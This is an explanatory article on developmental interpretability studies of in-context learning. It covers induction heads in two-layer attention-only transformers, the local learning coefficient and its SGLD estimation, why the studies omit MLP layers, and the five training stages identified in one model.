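# Attention-Only Toy Transformers in Developmental Interpretability Studies of In-Context Learning

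## Induction heads, MLP layers and the local learning coefficient

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. It compares saved copies of the network (checkpoints) from many points in training to find periods when something new appears, whereas most interpretability research analyzes a finished network. Its best-known results on language models concern in-context learning (ICL), the use of earlier text in an input to predict later text better, without changing the network's weights.

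Some of those results cover dozens of models of different sizes, with and without MLP layers. Others come from one small design, a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, with about 3.4 million weights, and used a number called the local learning coefficient (LLC) to help divide its training into stages. Full-size language models have MLP layers, so it matters what those layers do and what a network can still compute without them.

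### What a transformer computes, with and without MLP layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually followed, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

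The later studies use the description of the transformer from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, Anthropic, 2021). Every position in the input has a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as an embedding of the token at that position. Each layer takes a linear projection of this vector, computes an output from the projection, and adds that output to the vector. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer's output stays available to later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

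An attention head moves information from one position to another. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to that one, then applies a softmax to the dot products of the query and keys to get the attention weights. The head uses these weights to sum the value vectors and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that choosing where information comes from, which depends on the queries and keys, is separable from choosing what gets copied, which depends on the value and output matrices. In the model that Hoogland and colleagues trained, the residual stream has 256 dimensions and each layer has eight heads of 32 dimensions. Each head therefore works in a small subspace, and a later head can pick out what a particular earlier head wrote.

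An MLP layer processes each position separately, so it moves no information between positions. It passes the vector at each position through a hidden layer of neurons with a nonlinear activation and adds the result to the residual stream at that position. In a standard transformer, an MLP layer follows every attention layer, and MLP layers contain about two thirds of the parameters.

Without MLP layers the remaining network is close to linear. If one records the attention patterns on some input and holds them fixed, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens (Elhage and colleagues set layer normalization aside here, since most of it folds into neighboring weights). One can then multiply out the whole network into a sum of separate paths from input token to output logit and study each path alone. The depth of the model decides which paths exist:

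- With no attention layer, the model sees only the current token, and the best it can do is learn bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another.
- With one attention layer, it can also learn skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which an earlier A and the current B together make C more likely. The factored form has a cost. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".
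- With two attention layers, a head in the second layer can use what a head in the first layer wrote. In small attention-only models, Elhage and colleagues found, this composition served mainly one purpose, the induction head.

### One induction step, worked through

An induction head completes a repeated pattern by making [B] more likely after [A][B] … [A]. For example, the tokenizer used by Hoogland and colleagues splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". If a text has "D" at position 10, "urs" at position 11 and a second "D" at position 60, then [A] is "D" and [B] is "urs", and the head makes "urs" more likely at position 61.

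1. In the first layer, at position 11, a previous-token head attends to position 10 and copies the identity of that token into the stream. Position 11 now holds "urs" and, in another subspace, the information that "D" came just before.
2. In the second layer, at position 60, the induction head computes its query from the current token, "D". It computes its keys from the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at position 11 encodes "D" and not "urs". Query and key match, and the head attends to position 11.
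3. The same head copies the token at position 11 and raises the logit of "urs" as the next token.

The two heads together form the induction circuit. They are linked by K-composition, meaning that the later head's key depends on the earlier head's output. The three steps don't depend on which tokens A and B are, and Elhage and colleagues confirmed that the heads still work on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics are useless. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) turned this test into a definition that also applies to larger models, whose weights are much harder to read. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must attend to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). An appendix in Hoogland and colleagues'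 paper describes the prefix-matching score as attention to the first [A], but both the definition and the mechanism require attention to the [B] after it.

Step 2 requires two layers. The key at position 11 has to carry information about position 10, which is impossible in the first layer because no head has yet moved information between positions. A previous-token head in the same layer would not help, because all the heads in a layer run in parallel. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each head a trainable mixing weight that blends each token's key with the key of the token before it. With this "smeared key", even one-layer models acquired the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack.

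*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can solve this task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer needs to be. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) restates the bound as a requirement that the product of the number of heads, their dimension and the numerical precision grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. A one-layer transformer can therefore still solve the task for short inputs, but very inefficiently. The theorem does not establish which circuit a two-layer model will learn in training, so the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

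### The ICL score and the phase change

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning at each training checkpoint with an ICL score, which is the loss at the 500th token of the input minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A model with a loss of 4.0 nats at the 50th token and 3.6 at the 500th has a score of −0.4. A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra context. One part of the same paper reverses the subtraction and reports the gain as a positive 0.4.

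The score does not measure how good the model is, because it is a difference and stays the same if the model improves equally at both positions. Olsson and colleagues point out that the mechanism behind the score could change late in training even while the score stays flat.

Olsson and colleagues place the phase change between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. During this window, induction heads form, the ICL score falls from −0.15 nats or higher to about −0.4 nats, and a small bump appears in the loss curve. They saw the whole pattern in models with and without MLP layers, but not in ordinary one-layer models.

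### The local learning coefficient

Unlike prefix-matching and ICL scores, the LLC is useful even to someone who doesn't already know what to look for. It describes the shape of the loss around a given set of weights, particularly its degeneracy, which is how much the weights can vary near a solution without changing the loss.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through a volume. Take weights w₀ at a local minimum of the loss, a small ball around them, and a tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of all weights in the ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w₀ by less than ε. As ε goes to zero this volume shrinks, and it does so according to a fixed law:

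V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC. The constant c does not affect it. The multiplicity m is a positive integer, and in simple cases it is 1 and the logarithmic factor disappears. A small λ means the volume shrinks slowly and many nearby weights do almost as well as w₀. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ in terms of information. Once the tolerance is small, each further halving adds about λ bits to the number needed to specify the weights. On this interpretation, a lower LLC means a simpler solution.

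Three losses small enough to work by hand show what the number responds to.

For a model with one weight u and loss u², the loss is below ε when u lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2√ε, so the volume scales as ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. Changing the loss to 100u² makes the interval ten times shorter at every ε but does not change the exponent. The LLC therefore does not measure curvature, and picturing it as the width of a valley is somewhat misleading.

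For the loss u⁴, u may range between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. If ε drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, the length of this interval shrinks from about 0.63 to 0.2, whereas for u² it shrinks tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02. The second derivative of u⁴ at zero is zero, as it would be for a weight with no effect on the loss, so measures based on second derivatives at the minimum cannot distinguish the two. The LLC can, because it is 1/4 for u⁴ and 0 for a weight with no effect.

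The loss (u + v)² has two weights but depends only on their sum, so the low-loss region is a strip along the line u + v = 0. The strip's width is proportional to ε^(1/2) and its length depends only on the size of the ball, so its area is also proportional to ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. Changing coordinates to s = u + v and t = u − v gives the same answer, because the loss becomes s², which doesn't depend on t, and Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of variables leave the LLC unchanged. The loss u² + v² has the same number of parameters, but its low-loss region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1.

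The logarithmic factor appears in a loss such as u²v², where two flat lines cross. The area is then proportional to √ε · log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

Degeneracy of the third kind occurs throughout a transformer. An attention pattern depends on the query and key matrices only through their product, so any invertible transformation applied to one can be undone in the other. This gives a 32-dimensional head 32 × 32 = 1,024 directions in which its weights can move without changing the output. If the two-layer model of Hoogland and colleagues had no degeneracy, its LLC would be about 1.68 million, half its parameter count. Each direction that doesn't affect the output lowers this by 1/2.

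Nobody can compute λ exactly for a trained transformer. Researchers estimate it with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy method of sampling nearby weights. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) also measured it for single components in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They caution that SGLD estimates may be wrong in absolute value even where their order is right.

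### Why the theory suggests stages

The link from the LLC to stages of training comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian statistics for models in which different weights can give the same function. In Bayesian inference one keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights, the posterior, and updates it as data arrive. After n samples, the weight that the posterior puts on a region around a minimum w₀ depends on the region's free energy, the negative logarithm of its unnormalized posterior mass. Watanabe's formula, leaving out smaller terms, is

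F ≈ n · (loss at w₀) + λ · log n

and the region with the lowest F holds nearly all of the posterior.

A rough argument explains the second term. After n samples, weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing. The remaining weights fill a volume of about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of n^(−λ) is λ log n.

The formula describes a tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity that shifts toward accuracy as data accumulate, because n grows much faster than log n. Suppose one region has a loss of 3.00 and an LLC of 20, and another has a loss of 2.99 and an LLC of 50. The second region's loss term is smaller by 0.01n, but its complexity term is larger by 30 log n. With 10,000 samples, the posterior strongly favors the simpler region. The two regions are about equally probable near 31,000 samples, and with only ten percent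 more data the odds in favor of the more accurate region exceed a trillion to one. The posterior therefore stays concentrated in one region for a long time and then jumps to the other, and the loss falls and the LLC rises when it does. A series of such jumps would look like development in stages, which is why Hoogland and colleagues place their stage boundaries at plateaus of the estimated LLC curve.

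This result is about Bayesian inference, but the models were trained by gradient descent. Gradient descent moves a single set of weights in small steps, while a Bayesian posterior assigns probability to every region of weight space at once and can shift to a distant region without passing through those in between. The n in the formula is the number of samples, not training steps. Hoogland and colleagues call the connection an analogy and say that the general relation between the two processes remains to be understood. The most direct support they cite is a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, in which very small autoencoders went through sudden transitions under both Bayesian inference and gradient descent, with matching jumps in the estimated LLC.

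Hoogland and colleagues observed that the estimated LLC decreases in some stages, which fits the analogy between Bayesian and gradient-based learning poorly. The formula favors a lower λ when the loss is equal, but an idealized posterior would have favored the simpler region from the start instead of passing through the more complex one. They suspect that some difference between the two kinds of learning is responsible, and they leave a full explanation as an open problem.

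## Why the studies train models without MLP layers

Researchers could have kept the MLP layers in these small language models, since a standard transformer of the same width would not have been much harder to train. The papers give some reasons for leaving them out. Other reasons are plausible but unstated, and can only be inferred from how researchers use the model.

### Stated reasons

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, an earlier version of the paper introduced above, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) say they wanted to compare their measurements with earlier research that had found induction heads and related structures in two-layer attention-only transformers. They add that they do not study language models with MLP layers, "following prior work".

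The prior work only partly supports that remark. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, and some of those had MLP layers. The real precedent for leaving them out is the 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who wanted to start with the simplest transformers and work upward. Attention heads raised problems that earlier work on vision networks had not faced, and studying the heads alone allowed a cleaner mathematical treatment. Elhage and colleagues call the omission "a major weakness of our work" and admit that they had much less success with MLP layers. They thought real progress on those layers would require neurons that could be understood individually, and they had found few.

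The stated reasons for leaving out MLP layers are that the math is easier without them and that later researchers wanted results they could compare with the earlier ones.

### Inferred reason: the output splits into readable paths

Several of Hoogland and colleagues' measurements depend on the model's weights being readable, though they do not say they chose the design for that reason. A model with one attention layer is enough to illustrate this dependence.

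Write the token at position i as a vector t_i with a 1 in the place of that token and zeros elsewhere. The embedding matrix W_E turns it into the residual stream vector W_E t_i. Head h adds a weighted sum over the current and earlier positions j, with attention weights A^h_ij, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns the result into logits. Multiplying out gives

logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_(j≤i) A^h_ij · (W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E) t_j

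where W_V^h and W_O^h are the value and output matrices of head h. The first term is the direct path, which is limited to bigram statistics, and every other term belongs to a single head. The matrix in parentheses has one entry for each pair of tokens, and that entry is the amount by which attending to the first token raises the logit of the second. A similar product of the embedding, query and key matrices gives the attention score for each pair of tokens.

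Elhage and colleagues found heads that handle words whose tokenization depends on a preceding space. Their tokenizer keeps " Ralph" as one token but splits "Ralph", without the space, into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". If the attention weight is 0.8 and the matrix entry for " Ralph" and "alph" is 5, the head adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 to the logit of "alph". One can read this effect from the weights without looking at any neuron.

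These matrices are readable but very large. With a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, each has 25 million entries, and with the 50,000 tokens that Elhage and colleagues used, each has about 2.5 billion. They compare understanding a one-layer model to understanding a very large linear regression, in which every step is clear but nobody can hold the whole model in mind. To summarize a head, they look at the eigenvalues of its matrix. Mostly positive eigenvalues suggest that the head copies, meaning it raises the logits of the tokens it attends to. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model copy, though they warn that a head whose matrix has positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it attends to.

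A second attention layer adds terms in which one head moves information and a later head moves it again. With eight heads per layer, there are 64 such pairs. Elhage and colleagues measured how much these terms matter in a two-layer model of their own. They first ran the model normally and saved all attention patterns. In a second run, they kept those patterns fixed but did not add any head's output to the residual stream, which left only the direct path. In a third run, they added back the outputs that the heads had computed from the embeddings alone. This run includes the effect of each head acting singly but not of pairs, so the difference between its loss and the normal loss measures the pairs' contribution, which was small.

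The pairs matter much more for where heads attend. The same multiplication applies to the attention scores of the second layer, and it shows how strongly a later head's keys depend on what an earlier head wrote. Let W_QK be the product of the later head's query and key matrices and W_OV the product of the earlier head's output and value matrices. The score for this K-composition is then

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)

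minus the value one would expect from random matrices of the same shape. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Hoogland and colleagues used composition scores to pick out the first-layer heads that end up in the induction circuit.

An MLP layer breaks this decomposition because its activation function acts on the sum of the paths' contributions. One common activation function replaces negative numbers with zero. If the direct path sends 3 to a neuron and a head sends −2, the neuron outputs 1. Applying the function to each path separately would give 3 and 0, for a total of 3. Even with the attention patterns fixed, we can no longer say how much of the output came from each path. The composition score could still be computed in a model with MLP layers, but it would miss anything the first head sends to the second through the MLP layer between them.

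The expansion is not quite exact for Hoogland and colleagues' model either, because the model has layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream by a factor that depends on the input. The model also uses Shortformer embeddings, which add position information to the queries and keys but not to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues used a similar mechanism, and note that models with position information in the stream can build induction heads by a second algorithm. A test of the effect of MLP layers alone would therefore need to keep the position embedding the same.

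### Inferred reason: fewer places to look, and cheap runs

In the two-layer model, any learned change outside the embedding and unembedding must be in one of 16 attention heads or in a layer norm. A researcher who measures every head therefore covers nearly everything that can process context, although the heads hold only about 16 percent of the weights and most of the rest are in the embeddings. In a standard transformer, measuring only the heads would also miss the MLP layers.

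The runs also take little compute. Hoogland and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens, which took around six hours on one A100 GPU. They saved a checkpoint every ten steps, 5,000 in all, and used every tenth one for most of their analysis. Developmental work needs many checkpoints, because a stage that lasts 2,000 steps would be invisible with checkpoints 10,000 steps apart. Estimating the LLC requires a separate round of sampling at each checkpoint, so model size affects the compute needed for both training and sampling.

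Limited compute is a better explanation for the model's small size than for its lack of MLP layers, since two MLP layers of the usual width would have increased the parameter count by a little under a third. The path expansion and the wish for comparable results are more convincing reasons for leaving them out.

### How one design passed through four papers

Later papers reused the architecture and the results obtained with it. Wang and colleagues developed the refined LLC on "the same two-layer attention-only transformers". *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites the four earlier papers as precedent and refers readers to Hoogland and colleagues for the training details. It introduces susceptibilities, which estimate how a component of the network responds when the training data shift slightly, for example toward computer code. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang,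 Baker and colleagues, 2025) tracks susceptibilities through training, mainly in the model that Hoogland and colleagues had trained, and repeats the analysis on three more models with the same architecture and data but different initial weights and data order.

One sentence in *Embryology of a Language Model* lists MLP weights among the model's components. This must be a mistake, because the same section describes the model as having no MLPs, and Hoogland and colleagues list no MLP layer size in their settings.

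These four papers agree on the main structures, and the extra training runs make it unlikely that those structures are an accident of one initialization. Different measurements also pick out the same induction circuit, so the circuit is probably not an artifact of one of them. However, the papers are only partly independent. All four sample nearby weights with SGLD, and Baker and colleagues explain that their susceptibilities can be seen as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. George Wang and Daniel Murfet also co-wrote all four.

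The agreement between these papers is not evidence that their findings hold for other architectures. If the lack of MLP layers forces the heads to do work that they would not do in a standard transformer, all of the papers would show the same distortion. Their agreement also can't rule out distortions from the training data, a subset of a large public text collection called the Pile, or from the 5,000-token vocabulary, because the papers share both.

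### Simplified models in theoretical work

Theorists who want to prove how induction heads form remove more than the MLP layers. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) give the model a list of items, each followed by a label, then repeat one item and ask for its label. They use two attention layers with one head each and remove the MLP layers because these are "neither necessary nor useful for the task at hand". For the proofs, they also merge the query and key matrices, drop the value and output matrices, and append each layer's output to the stream instead of adding it, as a normal transformer would.

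If the vectors have D dimensions, this model has 28D² weights. Muşat and colleagues assume that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that rotating the data vectors doesn't change their distribution. They then prove that training never leaves a 19-dimensional subspace, whatever D is. In their experiments only three of the 19 directions grow large, and these correspond to the steps of an induction head:

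- each label attends to the item before it
- the repeated item attends to the label whose item matches
- the output layer copies that label

Training only these three directions gave almost the same learning curve, though learning was slightly faster. A proof for this reduced model shows that the three always appear in a fixed order and that the time to form the induction head grows with the square of the context length.

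The proof works by rotating the data and showing that the gradient rotates with it. An ordinary MLP layer applies its activation function to each neuron separately, so rotating its input generally wouldn't just rotate its output, and the proof would not carry over unchanged. The result shows that an induction head can form without MLP layers, but not whether one would form in the same way with them.

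*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies why training often stalls on a plateau before a new ability appears. The model predicts the next token in sequences that follow random n-gram statistics, which differ between sequences. A k-gram estimator looks for earlier places in the sequence where the last k − 1 tokens match the current ones and counts what came next. In the sequence "a b c a b", the 1-gram estimator gives a and b a probability of 2/5 each and c a probability of 1/5. The 2-gram estimator finds one earlier "b", followed by "c", and predicts "c" with certainty, much as an induction head would.

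Varre and colleagues use a simplified two-layer attention-only model because it is easier to analyze. Its first-layer attention depends only on position, and its single second-layer head has a fixed value matrix. They construct weights that implement the k-gram estimator for each k up to n, and prove that the gradient at these weights approaches zero as the sequences and the weights grow without limit. Training can therefore linger at a simpler estimator before reaching a better one. In their experiments, the plateaus of the loss matched the losses of the k-gram estimators.

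Researchers have also tracked the LLC of a small attention-only transformer as it learned to sort lists of numbers. They chose this task because others had already worked out how the model solves it.

### What the choice gains and what it risks

The best argument for the attention-only design is that a new measurement method should be tested on a model that is already well understood. The true LLC of a transformer is unknown, so researchers cannot check an estimate directly. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimator assumes weights at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Researchers can, however, compare the estimates with facts they have established by other means, and they have more such facts about the attention-only model than about any standard language model. If the LLC curve had shown no sign of the induction circuit forming, that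 would have been strong evidence against the estimates. *Embryology of a Language Model* uses the induction circuit in the same way, as "a through-line for comparison of methodologies".

Olsson and colleagues have weaker evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning once models include MLP layers, and weaker still for large models. They rate the evidence as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLP layers, and medium and only correlational in large models.

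One argument against the design is that MLP layers could well take over some of the heads' work. For example, a single head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make the unwanted "keep … in bay" more likely. An MLP layer after the attention layer could correct this. The head would only need to bring "keep" to the current position. One neuron could then respond to "keep" together with "in" and make "mind" more likely, while another responds to "keep" together with "at" and makes "bay" more likely. A model that can do this has less need to store common phrases in its heads, so heads that specialize in memorized phrases may exist partly because the MLP layers are missing.

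This is an inference, but there is some evidence that MLP layers can do such work. Varre and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues (not the autoencoder study mentioned earlier) in which an MLP layer selects the tokens that matter for an in-context n-gram task. That study trained the model in three separate phases and started its heads on different tokens, so ordinary training might not produce the same result. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some MLP neurons erase information from the residual stream, which could change what later heads can read.

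MLP layers process each position separately, so they cannot replace the attention head that performs the previous-token step. The induction circuit therefore seems more likely to carry over to models with MLP layers than the heads that memorize phrases are.

Elhage and colleagues dropped MLP layers because their method required understanding individual neurons, which was difficult in those layers. This difficulty also applies less to the LLC, which can be computed without understanding neurons. The refined LLC is defined for any chosen set of weights, including those of an MLP layer, although MLP layers make it harder to check what an estimate means.

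Some developmental work on in-context learning uses models with MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues followed such models, and the second transformer that Hoogland and colleagues trained has an MLP layer in each of its two blocks. This transformer learns linear regression from examples in its input, and Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to divide its training into stages, as they did for their language model. Their account of the language model's stages does depend on the attention-only design, as do the head types that later papers described in that model. They present both models as case studies and say that transformers with other architectures may develop differently.

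## Finding developmental stages in the two-layer attention-only model

Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of their language model into five stages, LM1 to LM5. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints and looked for places where the curve levels off. They then used separate measurements to find out what had changed in the model between those places, which is the only step that requires any idea of what the model might be learning.

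### The training run

The two-layer model trained for 50,000 steps. Each step used 102,400 tokens, made up of 100 texts that each filled the model's 1,024-token context. Training used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.05 and no dropout. The learning rate stayed at 0.001 throughout, so changes in the learning rate can't explain any bends in the curves.

The tokenizer is a reduced version of GPT-2's that keeps 5,000 of about 50,000 tokens, so it splits many common words into pieces. This affects how to interpret the first two stages.

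### Estimating the LLC at one checkpoint

Solving Watanabe's free energy formula for λ gives (F − n · loss at w₀) / log n, but the free energy F involves an integral over all weights near w₀, which nobody can compute for a transformer. Lau and colleagues get around this with a later result of Watanabe's. Multiply the loss term in the posterior by β = 1/log n, which flattens the posterior, and average n times the loss over it. This average matches F in its leading terms, and substituting it for F gives

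λ̂ = nβ · (mean loss of weights sampled near w₀ − loss at w₀)

The estimate comes from randomly perturbing the weights, while still favoring low loss, and measuring how much the loss rises. If it barely rises, many nearby weight settings perform about as well, and the estimate is low.

The sampled weights should follow a localized posterior, whose density is proportional to

exp(−nβ · L(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w₀‖²)

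where L is the loss. The product nβ determines how strongly the sampling favors low loss. Since n and β only ever appear together, one can think of β as adjusting the effective size of the dataset. The second term pulls the weights back toward the checkpoint with strength γ, so that the sampler doesn't drift off to a different solution. With γ = 100, a weight that has no effect on the loss would still wander around its starting value with a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1.

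SGLD produces the samples. It starts a chain at the checkpoint and repeats one update:

w ← w − (ε/2) · [nβ · ∇L(w) + γ · (w − w₀)] + random noise of variance ε

Each step computes the gradient ∇L on a small batch, so it takes about as much computation as a training step. This is the update given by Lau and colleagues. The version in Hoogland and colleagues' appendix halves γ and reverses the sign of both terms in the brackets, which would increase the loss and push the weights away from the checkpoint. The signs must be a misprint. Anyone reusing Hoogland and colleagues' value of γ would need to check the published code for the factor of two.

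They used these settings for the language models:

| Setting | Two-layer model | One-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Chains per checkpoint | 20 | 20 |
| Steps per chain | 200 | 200 |
| Step size ε | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Localization γ | 100 | 300 |
| nβ | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| Batch size | 100 | 100 |

LLC estimation uses the same sequence of batches and the same random noise at every checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues found that this smooths the LLC curve in their regression model without changing its overall shape. Estimating the curve for the two-layer model took about 200 GPU hours, while training the model took six.

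The value of nβ is far smaller than the original recipe's n/log n, which is about 324,000 for 5 million training samples. Hoogland and colleagues instead put the batch size of 100 into the same formula, which gives 21.7. They explain that a large nβ forces a very small step size, and the gradient then overwhelms the noise needed to explore the neighborhood. Compensating would require larger batches and longer chains.

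### The estimator on a loss with one weight

The loss u², whose LLC is 1/2, illustrates the effect of these settings. Without the localization term, the sampled u follows a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ) = 1/43.4, or 0.023. The mean loss is the mean of u², which is also 0.023. Since the loss at the minimum is zero, the estimate is 21.7 × 0.023 = 0.5, the correct value. The same calculation gives exactly 1/2 for 10u² and exactly 1/4 for u⁴.

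Now add the localization term with γ = 100. The variance shrinks to 1/(43.4 + 100), or 0.007, and the estimate falls to 0.15. For 10u² it is 0.41. For u⁴ it is less than 0.01. The true LLC ignores curvature, but the estimate depends on it heavily as soon as the pull toward the checkpoint is strong compared with the slope of the loss. (If the code really halves γ, the estimate for u² is 0.23.)

At a step size of ε = 0.001, the discrete steps of SGLD spread the samples slightly too widely, which makes the estimate for u² about 4 percent higher than exact sampling would give. For 100u², the chain diverges because each update multiplies u by about −1.2. At nβ = 324,000, even u² would require a step size below about 0.000006 to avoid this. This difficulty led Hoogland and colleagues to choose a smaller nβ.

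The example also helps to explain why the estimates for the language model are on the order of 100, far below 1.68 million, which is half its parameter count. Much of the gap may be real degeneracy, but strong localization would shrink the estimate even if there were no degeneracy. An estimate of 100 means that the sampled weights have an average loss 100/21.7 = 4.6 nats above the checkpoint's. Uniform guessing among 5,000 tokens gives a loss of 8.5 nats, so the sampling undoes a large part of what the model has learned. The LLC, by contrast, is defined in the limit where the allowed increase in loss goes to zero.

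### How far one can trust the sampler

The best evidence for the estimator comes from deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no activation functions between them. Their true learning coefficients are known from theory. Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with these values for networks of up to 100 million parameters and found close agreement, including at weights found by ordinary training. For an image network, whose true value is unknown, they recommend comparing estimates only between models that share a context, such as models that differ only in batch size.

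There is less theoretical support. *From Global to Local* (2025) argues that existing proofs that SGLD converges to the right distribution rely on assumptions that probably fail for neural networks with degenerate loss landscapes. For deep linear networks with more than one layer, two of the usual assumptions demonstrably fail. Near a degenerate minimum the loss can behave like u⁴, whose gradient grows faster than linearly with distance, so a step taken from far away can overshoot and land even farther from the minimum. These negative results are about sampling the whole posterior, whereas the LLC needs samples only from the region around a checkpoint, so they remove a guarantee without showing that the local estimates are wrong. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) concludes that the estimator is probably biased by an amount that depends on the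 step size, even with arbitrarily long chains.

Researchers tune the settings by trial. Hoogland and colleagues advise making ε large enough for each chain to settle but not so large that it diverges, γ as small as possible without letting chains move away to better solutions, and β as large as possible up to 1/log n. They plot the running estimate against the number of steps in the chain, which shows each kind of failure. They also check the settings at several points in training, since values that work at the end may fail earlier. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) also suggests varying ε and choosing a range where the estimate stops depending on it. That study settled on γ = 0.01, ten thousand times weaker than the localization in the two-layer language model, and discarded the first 2,500 of 4,000 steps in each chain.

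### From a curve to stage boundaries

The raw estimates are noisy, so Hoogland and colleagues fit a smooth curve through them with a Gaussian process. They then compute the curve's slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step and place a stage boundary wherever the slope is zero.

They use the logarithm of training time because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on. A slope of 0.001 per step corresponds to 0.9 per unit of log time at step 900 and to 17 at step 17,000. Late in training, a drift that would look flat on an ordinary time axis can therefore still count as change.

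A stage boundary is easy to find at a peak or trough of the LLC curve, where the slope passes through zero. If the curve rises, levels off and rises again, its slope may never reach exactly zero. For such cases, Hoogland and colleagues set a tolerance and accept a point as a boundary if the slope there is within the tolerance and flatter than at neighboring points. In the two-layer model, the boundaries at 6,500 and 8,500 steps are a peak and a trough. The LLC rises on both sides of the boundaries at 900 and 17,000 steps, so those two are more sensitive to the tolerance. The other choices they list as affecting the outcome are the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and whether to use log time. Once someone has fixed these choices, a program can find the stages without further judgment.

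### What forms in each stage

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in estimated LLC | What forms | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigram prediction | Bigram score |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common n-grams, use of position | n-gram score, removal of the positional embedding |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form | Previous-token matching score |
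| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads | Prefix-matching score, ICL score |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified | – |

**LM1.** To test for bigram learning, Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each token follows each other token in the training data. Their bigram score is the cross-entropy between these frequencies and the model's predictions at 5,000 randomly chosen positions. It is lowest when the predictions match the frequencies exactly, and so depend only on the current token. The score reaches its minimum around step 900, about 0.3 nats above the best possible value. It then rises, as expected if the model has started to use earlier tokens as well. The predictions that improve during LM1 include the second halves of words such as "ab/out" and "des/ire".

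**LM2.** Up to step 900, the model makes almost no use of position. Setting its positional embedding to zero hardly changes the loss anywhere in the context. After that, the same intervention increases the loss more and more. The embedding also becomes more regular, and by step 6,400 a single direction accounts for 94.2 percent of its variance, so the 1,024 positions lie roughly along a line, with neighbors close together. Hoogland and colleagues point out that this would make it easier for a head to attend to several recent tokens at once, which it needs to do to learn n-grams.

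The n-gram score compares the model's loss on ordinary text with its loss on the last token of 1,000 common n-grams. If the loss is 4 nats on the third token of an average text and 2 nats on the third token of common 3-grams, the score is 2. The ordinary loss serves as a baseline so that a general improvement with context isn't mistaken for n-gram learning. The scores for 3-grams and 4-grams rise steeply during LM2.

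Hoogland and colleagues built their list of common n-grams by splitting each entry in the full GPT-2 vocabulary with their own smaller tokenizer and keeping the first 1,000 entries of each length. Every n-gram on the list is therefore a single token for GPT-2. Typical n-grams that the model learns in this stage are "L/in/ux" and "P/y/th/on". A model with the full vocabulary would not need to learn these, though it might memorize longer phrases instead. The score shows that the model learned to put split words back together, but it is weaker evidence that a model with a normal vocabulary would go through a stage of phrase memorization.

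**LM3.** During the third and fourth stages, two first-layer heads (2 and 5) become previous-token heads, as measured by their attention to the preceding token in random sequences. Their scores rise through both stages. The loss barely falls in LM3, the only one of the five stages in which the estimated LLC decreases.

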